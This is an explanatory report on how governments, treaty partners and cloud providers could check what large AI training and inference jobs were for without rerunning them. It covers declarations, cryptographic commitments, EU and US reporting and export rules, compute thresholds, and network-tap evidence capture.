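# Verifying the declared purpose of large AI training and inference jobs without repeating the computation

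## What a declaration says and what has to be checked

Companies train and run the largest AI models in data centres that hold thousands of specialised chips. A visitor to one could not tell what the chips were calculating. A government, a treaty partner or the cloud provider that rents out the chips may want to know what a particular job is for, and may want better evidence than the company's word. Most proposals for getting that evidence start with a declaration, a statement of what ran, on which machines, when and for what purpose. Somebody else then checks the declaration, a step researchers call verification. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use, distinguishes monitoring, which produces a report of what happened, from verification, which establishes that the report is true. Much of the technology for verification exists only as designs and laboratory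 tests.

The operator runs the hardware and files the declaration, and the verifier checks it. Technical papers call the operator the "Prover", a term from cryptography. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) allow the operator to be a private company or a government answering for the companies on its territory, and the verifier to be a government body or a third party. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) assumes that the operator may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Under that assumption, the verifier only needs to make detection likely, rather than make cheating impossible.

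### Training, inference and the size of a job

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, together with a program that applies them to an input. Training adjusts the weights. The program feeds the model a batch of data, measures how wrong the output is, works out how the error would change if each weight moved a little (this list is the gradient), nudges all the weights accordingly and goes on to the next batch. Baker and colleagues write the step, slightly simplified, as

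*W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ)

where *W*ᵢ stands for the weights before step *i*, *g*ᵢ for the gradient on that step's data, and *u* for the rule that turns gradients into a change of weights. A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. The weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so the operator splits them across many chips, which exchange intermediate results over a fast internal network. Now and then the operator saves a copy of all the weights, a checkpoint, which can take up terabytes. Each state of the model follows from the state before it and a known batch of data, so anyone who holds two neighbouring checkpoints, the code and the data in between can recompute that stretch alone.

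Inference is the use of a model whose weights stay fixed. The model reads a prompt and then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A large inference job may use as many chips as a training run, but it consists of many small calculations, most of them independent of each other, and it continually sends results out of the building to customers. Training and inference can overlap. Some training methods have the model generate answers and then train it on them, and a company can also train on the answers it serves to customers.

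The usual unit for the size of a job is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Shavit puts the speed of an NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre chip, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ per day. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train, or about 3,640 days of work for one H100 and a year for ten. Shavit projects that training a model with a trillion weights would take 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or a year for about 4,000 chips. These training times assume that every chip runs at full speed, which none does in practice.

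Baker and colleagues call a job large when it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Four thousand H100s running at peak speed for ninety days would do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold is deliberately loose and excludes small jobs. Verifying those would intrude on ordinary computers and require more precise instruments than most of the proposals offer.

### Four questions about one job

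A declaration can be an ordinary database entry. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies keep a database of everything their chips do, with columns for the type of work, the user, the chip type, the time window, the chip-hours, the model, the data and whether the output feeds into training. One example row records a research job of 96,000 chip-hours (4,000 chips for a day) and lists the training script, the dataset and the name of the employee who owns the job.

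That format has no column for purpose, so a verifier could confirm every entry in a row and still not know what the job was for. Dean and Larsen have people and AI classifiers sort the rows afterwards into work that makes AI more capable and work that does not, but they admit that the first group is hard to define precisely.

Suppose a company declares a ninety-day run on 4,000 chips that trains a model on protein data, for the purpose of designing drugs. A verifier could want to know four different things about it:

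1. Did the declared computation take place?
2. Did anything else run?
3. Did the computation serve its stated purpose?
4. Was it useful?

These questions can easily have different answers. The run may have happened exactly as declared while a second, undeclared job used spare capacity on the same chips. Or the records may be accurate, with no other job running, but the company never meant to design drugs and wanted the model as a component of something else. The declaration may also be entirely honest even though the model turns out to predict no better than last year's. And a model can be excellent at drug design even if the company lied about its training data.

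Checking that the declared run took place and checking that nothing else ran require different kinds of evidence. Records and recomputation can settle the first, but they provide no evidence about the second, which covers all the remaining hours of all the machines. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) treats the second as the core of the verifier's task. The operator states what a chip is running, and the verifier must check that it runs nothing else.

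Purpose is even harder to check because, as Shavit points out, training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Inspecting the machines cannot show whether the result is useful. That depends on what it does for drug design, and someone has to say beforehand what would count as an advance.

Policy documents tend not to separate claims about how an AI system is used from claims about physical facts such as chip counts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief for policymakers, lists chip counts, data practices, location and "whether an AI system was being used in a particular industry" together as things that could be verified. A verifier can count chips, but the brief doesn't explain how a verifier would establish the industry.

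### The breakdown by Baker and colleagues

Baker and colleagues have divided the problem most carefully so far, adapting a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They start from the goal that all large-scale AI computing complies with the agreed rules. This goal is met if two conditions hold: every declared use complies, and no undeclared use exists. They then divide each condition further.

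| Subgoal | What the verifier confirms | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared models and outputs came about in the way the operator claims | Did the declared computation take place? |
| 1.B | The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require | Did it serve its stated purpose? (in part) |
| 2.A | Known data centres did no large undeclared work | Did anything else run? |
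| 2.B | Nobody has large hidden data centres or hidden collections of chips | Did anything else run? |

Subgoal 1.A covers training, inference and non-AI work such as physics simulations, since the same chips can do all three. Subgoal 1.B exists because an operator can declare a job honestly and still break the rules, for instance by declaring a dataset that contains prohibited material and hoping that nobody checks it.

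An operator that wants to hide a violation needs to evade the checks for only one subgoal, and will pick the one with the weakest checks. If a scheme would expose false training records nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only three times in ten, its overall detection rate is about three in ten. But Baker and colleagues note that several small violations under different subgoals can add up to a large one, so they suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal at, say, half the overall threshold.

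The scheme covers the first two of the four questions fully and the other two only slightly. Subgoal 1.B can be used to check purpose only if someone has already translated that purpose into a measurable property of models, data or code. In Baker and colleagues' example, a limit on military models might become a limit on weapons data in the training set. This is a reasonable proxy, but only a proxy, and they say that deciding which technical rules achieve a policy aim is outside the scope of their work. In the drug example, a verifier working under 1.B could confirm that the dataset consists of proteins, but not what the company means to do with the model, because that is not a property of the dataset.

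The scheme does not cover usefulness. The closest measure is a test score, since a verifier could confirm under 1.B that a model performs as well as its developer says. That would not show whether the model's performance helps anyone design a drug.

Later work has mostly kept the same scope. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the checking of a company's disclosure into two parts, that the visible computing follows the claimed allocation and that no computing is hidden. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a device for 1.A and 2.A and leaves compliance and hidden data centres to other work. This scope is sensible, since nobody can judge the purpose of a computation without knowing which computation it was, but "verified" in this literature usually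 doesn't mean that the purpose has been checked.

### Why the verifier does not simply run the job again

Repeating a large training run is an impractical way to check it for several reasons, the plainest being that it takes as much computing as the run itself. For Shavit's trillion-weight model, the verifier would need its own 4,000 chips for a year, and a verifier responsible for ten such operators would need 40,000. It would reach its verdict a year after training had ended, when the model might already be in wide use. Shavit guesses that operators would accept an overhead of 1% on their training costs far more readily than one of 20%, and full repetition would add 100%.

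Verification can take even more computation than retraining the model. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for checking the integrity of training in scientific work, requires the verifier to do a complete reference run. On models of 300,000 weights, the whole procedure took 1.7 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining. Those models are tiny, and the exact ratio may not hold for large ones, but the reference run would still be as long as the original.

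To repeat many large jobs faithfully, the verifier also needs the operator's kind of chip, because results differ slightly between chip models. A rival state may have manufactured that chip, and the verifier may not trust it. Emulating one chip on another is impractical. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that it would cost around 10,000 times as much as the original job.

Small hardware-level variations make two runs of the same training diverge even on identical chips, so the verifier must decide how much difference to accept. This last problem looks the easiest to solve. Baker and colleagues report that operators could remove the randomness from inference with little overhead, and that in some training experiments the randomness was small compared with the discrepancies that indicate a false record.

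Repeating the computation would also expose secrets. To repeat a training run, the verifier needs the code, data and weights, which are most of what an AI company needs to protect from theft. To repeat an inference job, it needs the customers' prompts. Shavit and Baker et al. both propose doing sensitive checks in a "trusted cluster", a facility that both sides have secured and cut off from outside networks. Shavit's version is meant for small amounts of training and inference. A cluster large enough to repeat whole jobs would amount to a second frontier data centre, which both sides would have to guard.

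If the verifier repeated the whole run, a matching result would go some way towards showing that the declared run took place, although Shavit warns that an operator might construct a false record that leads to the same weights. The match would not show what else the chips did in those ninety days, or why the company wanted the model. Most proposals therefore have the verifier repeat only a small random sample of the computation and use other evidence for the rest.

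### Commitments

A check on part of a job works only if the operator cannot rewrite the records after learning which part the verifier has picked. Nearly every verification method relies on a commitment to prevent this. A commitment uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A tiny change in the file gives an unrelated fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file.

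In the drug example, the company saves a checkpoint on day 30 and sends the verifier its 64-character fingerprint, while the checkpoint itself stays in the building. On day 100 the verifier asks to see that checkpoint. The company produces it inside a secured facility, where a program computes the fingerprint again. If the company has altered even one weight since day 30, the new fingerprint will not match the original.

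A verifier could guess the contents of a short record, such as "purpose: drug design", by hashing a few hundred likely phrases until one matched. To prevent this, the operator adds a long random number to the record before hashing it and reveals the number later.

Operators can also commit to the training data and settings before a run begins, as Shavit suggests. They cannot yet know what weights will result, so it is much harder to invent a history that fits the weights afterwards. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, join the commitments into a chain. Every training step adds an entry covering the weights and the data, and each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can later remove or reorder a step unnoticed. Their system also re-runs occasional steps, and it made training at most 1.19 times slower on a model with two billion weights.

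A commitment proves that a record existed at a certain time and has not changed since, but the record may still be false. An operator can commit to an invented dataset as easily as to a real one, though it cannot then revise the invention to suit the verifier's questions. Commitments can also help the verifier find undeclared work if someone other than the operator makes them. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, devices on the cables fingerprint and timestamp everything that enters or leaves the data centre, and the verifier may later pick any fingerprint and ask for the data behind it. The operator then has to produce that data and show which declared job it belongs to.

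## Who can be required to declare a job, and under which rules

Commitments are of little use unless somebody can require the operator to file a declaration. The rules now in force in Europe and the United States apply to models above a certain size, to the companies that make them, or to shipments of chips, but not to computing jobs as such. An operator may have to state a purpose under one rule and a FLOP count under another without connecting the two.

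### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) contains the broadest duty to report a job's size. This duty applies to "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Article 51 presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will, so a company planning a very large run may have to notify before the run ends. The developer must identify itself and show that the model meets the threshold, but need not say what the model is for.

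The developer must record the model's purpose in a separate file, the technical documentation required by Article 53 and Annex XI of the EU AI Act. This file must cover the training data, the FLOP count, the training time and "the tasks that the model is intended to perform". The developer keeps it and gives it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

The Act also defines purpose, though for finished AI systems rather than computing jobs. In Article 3, "intended purpose" means "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This definition suits product safety, where a regulator wants to hold a company to its claims about a product, but it is little help to a verifier who suspects a hidden aim, because it excludes any aim the company never wrote down.

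The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had approached OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But developers calculate their own FLOP counts, which go unchecked until an official asks for the logs behind them.

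The drug company from the earlier example would probably not have to notify anyone. Its run of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is three times the threshold, but a model that handles only proteins is not general-purpose. The Act also exempts models developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". An operator that can claim this purpose falls outside the Act altogether, so even operators with other purposes have a reason to claim it.

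### The American reporting rule and its revocation

For fifteen months, the United States had a rule that would have required the protein run to be reported. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make companies report "any ongoing or planned activities related to training" certain powerful models. The interim threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The protein run used about 300 times the lower threshold. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

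In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, proposed a rule to implement the order through quarterly reports. Companies would have disclosed work planned for the next six months and then answered follow-up questions from BIS. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. It had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

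Even if the rule had taken full effect, the government would have learned only that a run was planned, how large it was and who was behind it. The rule did not require anyone to state the run's purpose, and BIS planned no inspections.

States have partly filled the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report before they release a new one. The report must list the model's "intended uses", but nobody routinely checks that list. Illinois has also passed a frontier model bill, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum. The federal government now has an informal practice instead of a reporting rule. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release, and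 reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Export controls and rented chips

For decades, export regulators have asked buyers how they will use goods. A company applying for a US licence to ship restricted chips abroad must name the recipient and the end use. Buyers describe their business and what they will do with the goods on a Bureau of Industry and Security form, the Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser. Exporters must also look out for warning signs, such as a customer who won't discuss the end use, and the bureau tells them not to "self-blind" by avoiding such information.

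BIS officers check some of these statements by visiting buyers before granting a licence or after the goods arrive. They made more than a thousand such visits worldwide in the 2023 fiscal year. On a visit, an officer can confirm that the chips are in the named building, but not what they calculated last month. Even the number of chips can be hard to establish. Hashim and colleagues report that at congressional hearings in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion of its chips to China through a customer called Megaspeed, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his statement that he had counted every chip shipped there.

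BIS has long held that a foreign customer who remotely uses a chip in an American data centre has not received an export. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. That rule was also unfinished when Executive Order 14110, one of its two legal bases, was revoked a year later. In May 2025 BIS took a narrower approach, warning exporters and cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew that a customer would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of a Chinese party. Under this guidance, a job's purpose can make it unlawful without a licence, but only if the provider knows that purpose.

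| Rule | Status | Size | Identity | Purpose | Who checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | In force | Yes | Yes | No | The Commission may demand documents and test the model |
| EU model documentation | In force | Yes | Yes | Intended tasks | The same, on request |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | BIS would have sent follow-up questions |
| California SB 53 | In force | As trigger only | Yes | Intended uses | Nobody routinely |
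| US export-licence statements | In force | Number of chips | Yes | End use | BIS visits some sites |
| US cloud-customer rule | Proposed 2024, not final by January 2025 | As trigger | Yes | In part | The cloud provider |

### Cloud providers as intermediaries

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that companies renting out AI chips should have to identify their customers and report suspicious activity, as banks do. The provider would verify each customer's identity, including its ultimate owner. If a customer ordered more computing than a set threshold, the provider would keep records and inform the government, which could then tell the provider to refuse or cut off particular customers. This would be more precise than an export ban, since a government can end a rental at any time but cannot easily recall an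 exported chip.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that providers also secure the models and data they host, keep records, verify what customers report and, in some cases, enforce the rules. Providers are attractive for this role because there are few large ones and they already have some of the relevant information. They bill by the chip-hour, so they know how much a customer used and when, and they can observe some technical measurements without reading the customer's data. Whether those measurements, such as power draw and other telemetry, reveal what kind of job is running is a technical question.

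A customer's identity is also weak evidence of purpose. If an established pharmaceutical company rents 4,000 chips for ninety days and says it is designing drugs, the claim is at least plausible. The same claim from a three-month-old shell company would deserve closer scrutiny. A provider that checks identity can tell the two apart without seeing any code, though it will not catch a pharmaceutical company that has a second, undeclared purpose.

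The scheme has two structural weaknesses. The first is that a customer may split a job across several providers, none of which sees all of it, so somebody has to combine their reports. Heim and colleagues give the government that task. The second, which is harder to repair, is that some of the largest AI developers own their data centres or belong to the company that does, so there is no independent provider to report them. Where there is one, it earns money from the customer it is supposed to report. Customer checks are therefore most useful for small and foreign developers who rent, and least useful for the biggest jobs.

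### The American bills of late 2026

Three bills before Congress would create a federal regulator for the most advanced models. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The oldest bill is the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the July version set tiers of duties that increased with developer size, including independent audits and incident reports, and would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. Representative Lori Trahan's later revision leaves stronger state laws in force and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval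 before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations for verification.

The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published as a discussion draft on 2 December, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. It also goes furthest towards regulating the computation itself, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, could require a company to set and obey limits "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the obvious input to limit, but enforcing that limit would require the company to declare how much of its computing goes into development and how much into everything else, which means sorting jobs by purpose. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

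California Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act to cap frontier AI compute* explains that the bill would require large developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their computing between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. It would also cap the share used for research and development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, add that a developer would have to wait for a set period after finishing a model before using it internally to automate AI research. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

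Under this second provision, running a model to answer a customer is lawful, but running the same model on the same chips to help design its successor is not. No other bill here makes legality depend so directly on what an inference job is for. In an illustration from Dean and Larsen's proposal for disclosing how a company uses its computing, capabilities research takes 66% of the company's computing without a slowdown and 20% with one. A company under a cap would therefore have a strong motive to relabel research as something else. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be reliable if companies had that motive, but argue that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6%. At a company with 100,000 chips, that is 6,000 chips, more than the whole protein run needs.

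### A treaty that starts from the chips

The American and European rules require a report once a job is large enough. Under a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, a country could instead keep running AI chips only as long as an international agency could verify that it used them solely for permitted activities. The treaty's article on chip use is modeled on nuclear safeguards, under which a state may keep nuclear material if inspectors can confirm that its use is peaceful.

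The article covers clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about twenty years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the treaty would cover clusters far too small to matter under the EU's rule. But an operator could not avoid supervision by keeping each job small.

The drafters consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous research, and they expect the second task to become harder as models improve. They also assume that today's remote monitoring has security holes, so until better technology exists, inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to be off. The agency could use different methods at different clusters, partly because militaries and intelligence services may not want inspectors in their data centres. That concession may be needed to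 get states to sign, but it allows lighter checks at some of the places where a false statement of purpose would matter most. The EU made a similar choice when it excluded military and national security uses from the AI Act.

### Whether a compute threshold catches the right jobs

Legislators like FLOP thresholds because a developer can estimate a training run's compute before it begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But compute has always been a proxy for capability, and it now predicts capability less well than it used to.

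In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He was responding to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Some of the most capable models in the world therefore fall below the threshold in Executive Order 14110 and SB 53, which was meant to cover such models.

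*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that many plans for international agreements assume that only large, visible clusters can train dangerous models. If training frontier models takes less than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases "considerably less", then smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement concerns most models and is consistent with Anthropic's strongest ones having used more.

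Under SB 53, a company that has trained one model above the law's compute threshold counts as a frontier developer, and remains one even if its later models fall below the threshold. But it has to publish a report before releasing a model, including the model's intended uses, only if that model is itself above the threshold. A frontier developer may therefore not have to publish reports for most of its new models.

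The arithmetic supports much of backslashN's worry. At full speed, 4,000 H100s need about 290 days for 10²⁶ operations and 29 days for 10²⁵. Hiding 4,000 chips is difficult but much easier than hiding 100,000. If the computing needed for a given level of capability fell threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. A threshold written into a statute would stay the same unless someone had the power to revise it.

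Lowering the compute threshold brings in companies that nobody meant to regulate. The technology investor David Sacks attacked a draft bill, which he says Anthropic wrote, for classing models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He is right about the direction, because a fixed threshold covers more firms each year as chips get cheaper. SB 27 addresses this by adding a spending condition. Lifland and colleagues explain that its strictest rules apply only to developers that have trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP and have also spent more than $1 billion on frontier research within twelve months. A start-up that rents a few thousand chips for a month would meet the first condition but not the second.

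A limit could also depend on how well the model performs instead of the resources used to train it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. It is also harder to use as a trigger for declarations, because a developer plans the number of chips and days before a run starts but can only forecast the loss.

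These adjustments still leave out inference, which is the largest omission. The EU's threshold and the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations both count only operations spent on training, so an operator could run a finished model on 4,000 chips for ninety days, doing research of any kind, without triggering either. For a regulator interested in the purpose of large jobs, a trigger based on the company or the cluster is better than one based on the model, because it covers inference and doesn't become outdated each time training becomes more efficient. FLOP counts would still be useful for deciding which declared jobs to look at first.

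### The argument over mandatory declaration

Companies can declare jobs voluntarily, and Anthropic has started to disclose how it uses its computing. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its computing, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems so that they can monitor such figures. This weakens any claim that disclosure is impossible. But a company can stop publishing when the numbers become embarrassing, each company can choose its own categories, and those with the most to hide need not take part. In a 2026 release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Representative Sara Jacobs argues that no other industry gets to police itself and that AI shouldn't be an exception.

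A legal duty to declare a job's purpose is useful even where nobody can yet verify the declaration. Once a false declaration carries a penalty, an executive has to put a specific statement on file, and any engineers who know it is false become potential witnesses. Later checks can also test the statement. A vague form would lose these benefits, because an answer such as "research and development" is true of almost any job.

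Companies object first that declarations would expose trade secrets. A list of jobs with dates, sizes and datasets would show a competitor what a developer is investing in, and a government database of such lists would attract spies. Operators can partly address this by filing totals and commitments instead of the list, and the AI Act obliges officials to protect confidential business information. These protections work well for totals, which Anthropic is willing to publish anyway, but less well for purpose, since somebody will eventually have to read individual records to judge what a job was for.

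Declaration rules can also threaten customers' privacy. Some customers pay for agreements under which the AI company keeps no record of their prompts. Dean and Larsen treat the classification of this computing as a separate problem. Regulators can reply that a declaration need only give the kind of service and the number of chip-hours, much as a telephone company can report traffic without recording calls. That protects customers but leaves the purposes of a great deal of inference unverified. A legislature should accept that loss openly, because the alternative is to give the state a right to read private conversations with AI systems.

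For the largest developers, cost is the weakest objection to requiring declarations. They already track chip-hours to allocate and pay for them, and a company that spends a billion dollars a year on research can afford a compliance office. The objection is sound for small firms, and the right response is a spending condition like the one in SB 27. Some forms of verification are expensive, but that expense is separate from the cost of filing.

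The last objection is that a government that knows the purpose of every large computing job, and can halt the ones it dislikes, could punish a company for its politics, favour a rival or take the technology for its own use. MONITOR's licences and the emergency orders in the SAFE AI Act would make that knowledge more powerful. The sponsors answer that their draft includes due process and leaves states free to write their own rules, and MONITOR and FRONTIER would have independent organisations do the checking. Separating the body that checks from the body that punishes does offer protection, as do limits on what the checker may pass on. But these safeguards depend on courts and legislatures that remain willing to enforce them against their own government, and a treaty's drafters cannot assume that every country that signs will have them. The objection is a good reason to collect less information.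 A declaration that names a category, a size and a responsible person is much less useful to an abusive government than a live feed from every data centre.

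## Turning a stated purpose into testable claims and fixing the evidence

A company can declare that a job is for "medical AI" without revealing any secrets, but a verifier cannot test that label directly because no instrument in a data centre can detect a job's purpose. The company and the verifier have to restate the purpose as claims about the model, the data, the code, the amount of computing and the recipients of the output, all of which leave traces. They also have to ensure that those traces are preserved unaltered until someone checks them.

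### From a purpose to a set of claims

Baker and colleagues give examples of such restating in a table of possible rules for AI. Each row turns a policy goal into a rule, and the rule into a property of models, data or code. For transparency, the rule is that developers disclose how much computing each large model took to train. A verifier who can examine the model's design and the quantity of training data can calculate that amount. For sharing the benefits of AI between countries, the rule is that foreigners get access to a particular model, and the verifier checks that the answers they receive come from that model. For upholding social norms such as truthfulness, the rule sets requirements for the data used in the last stage of training and for the filters that screen users' requests.

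The testable claim in the transparency row captures almost all of the original goal, because that goal was already about a quantity. The claim in the norms row misses much of its goal, because a developer can install the required filter and still have an untruthful model.

A stated purpose, like a norm, has to be made specific before it can be tested. Suppose a company says it is training a model to help doctors diagnose disease. It first has to replace that aim with a description of a product, such as a model that is good at diagnosis and that hospitals will use. This description leaves out why the company wants the model. A firm that hopes to sell to hospitals and a firm that wants a strong biology model for something else could file the same description.

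The company then turns the description into properties. "Good at diagnosis" becomes a test score, "medical" becomes a share of the training data, and "hospitals will use it" becomes a customer list. These properties leave out everything else the model can do. Medical literature in the training data also describes how infections spread, and a high diagnosis score doesn't show that the model lacks other abilities.

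The last step is to set the thresholds. Baker and colleagues' methods are meant for large amounts of computing, so they can cover a rule about 90% of a model's training data but not necessarily all of it. If the computation is spread evenly over the data, the remaining 10% of a 10²⁵ FLOP run is 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the total used to train GPT-3.

Where a technical rule cannot capture the policy goal precisely, Baker and colleagues suggest cautious thresholds that officials reassess from time to time. This is sensible for a limit on size but helps less with purpose, because officials learn nothing more about why the company wants the model by raising the required medical share from 90% to 95%.

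### A sample declaration

Say the company uses 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so these ones average 40% of their peak, a figure engineers call utilisation. The run needs 10²⁵ FLOP:

10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

Spread over 10,000 chips, that is 694 hours, or 29 days.

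In the table below, a line is measurable if an instrument or a calculation can produce the number. It is inspectable if a person or a program can settle it by checking a record. It is a matter of judgement if two competent people could disagree after looking at the same record.

| Line | What the company declares | Status | What the line leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 10,000 chips at one named site, peak 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each | Measurable | Chips at other sites |
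| Time | 1 to 29 March | Measurable | The weeks before and after |
| Computing | 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation; 6.9 million chip-hours | Measurable | Whether the chips could have done more |
| Model | Fingerprints of the starting weights, each checkpoint and the final weights | Inspectable | What else the model can do |
| Code | Fingerprint of the training program | Inspectable | Nearly everything about purpose |
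| Data | At least 90% medical text and scans, with a source for each file | Inspectable, though "medical" takes judgement | The other 10% |
| Performance | At least 85% on a diagnosis test written by three hospitals | Measurable | Whether the test predicts any benefit to patients |
| Recipients | 40 named hospitals and nobody else | Inspectable | What the hospitals do with the output |
| Purpose | To help doctors diagnose disease earlier | Judgement | Whether it is true |

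A company could hide a great deal of computing by understating its utilisation. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and on how well engineers have tuned it. They suggest calculating how many chip-hours a declared job can account for by dividing its operations by the product of the chip's peak hourly output and a deliberately high utilisation. If the verifier believes a competent operator would have reached 50%, the medical run accounts for only 5.6 million chip-hours, and the company has to explain the other 1.4 million, a fifth of the total.

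Baker and colleagues propose several ways to check the data line. A program can compare the frequency of words and symbols with what is normal for that kind of data. The operator can show where a sampled file appears in a public dataset, or name the outside party that supplied it. An AI model can also read a sample and look for anything odd. An operator that had disguised its data might pass any one of these checks, so they work better together and alongside other evidence.

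The purpose line has no comparable test. The closest is what Baker and colleagues call a sanity check, which means judging whether the declared activity fits the organisation's aims and incentives. They give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. A firm with forty hospital contracts would easily pass such a check even if it also had a second use for the model in mind.

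### Capturing the evidence

The company holds nearly all the records behind these lines. Commitments stop it from rewriting them later, but it could commit to invented records from the start. One remedy is to take evidence from the cables, where the company cannot choose what to write down. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, sets out how this could work between rival states:

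1. **Tap.** A network tap sits on the cable between a group of chips and the outside world and copies everything that crosses, without interpreting any of it.
2. **Hash.** The tap cuts the stream into groups of packets (the small units in which networks carry data) and computes a fingerprint of each group. Only the fingerprints go to the verifier, and both sides note when each one arrives.
3. **Stored record.** The company keeps the traffic itself in readable form, or keeps enough to regenerate it exactly. It also recomputes the fingerprints from its own copy, to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
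4. **Manifest.** The company writes a list that links the fingerprints to particular files and requests. Without it, a fingerprint might cover the end of one doctor's question and the beginning of an unrelated download, and the verifier could not tell.
5. **Challenge.** Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random. The company brings the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside its own building, where machines belonging to each side rebuild the files, compare them with the fingerprints and the manifest, re-run the computation and screen it against the rules. A short verdict is all that leaves.

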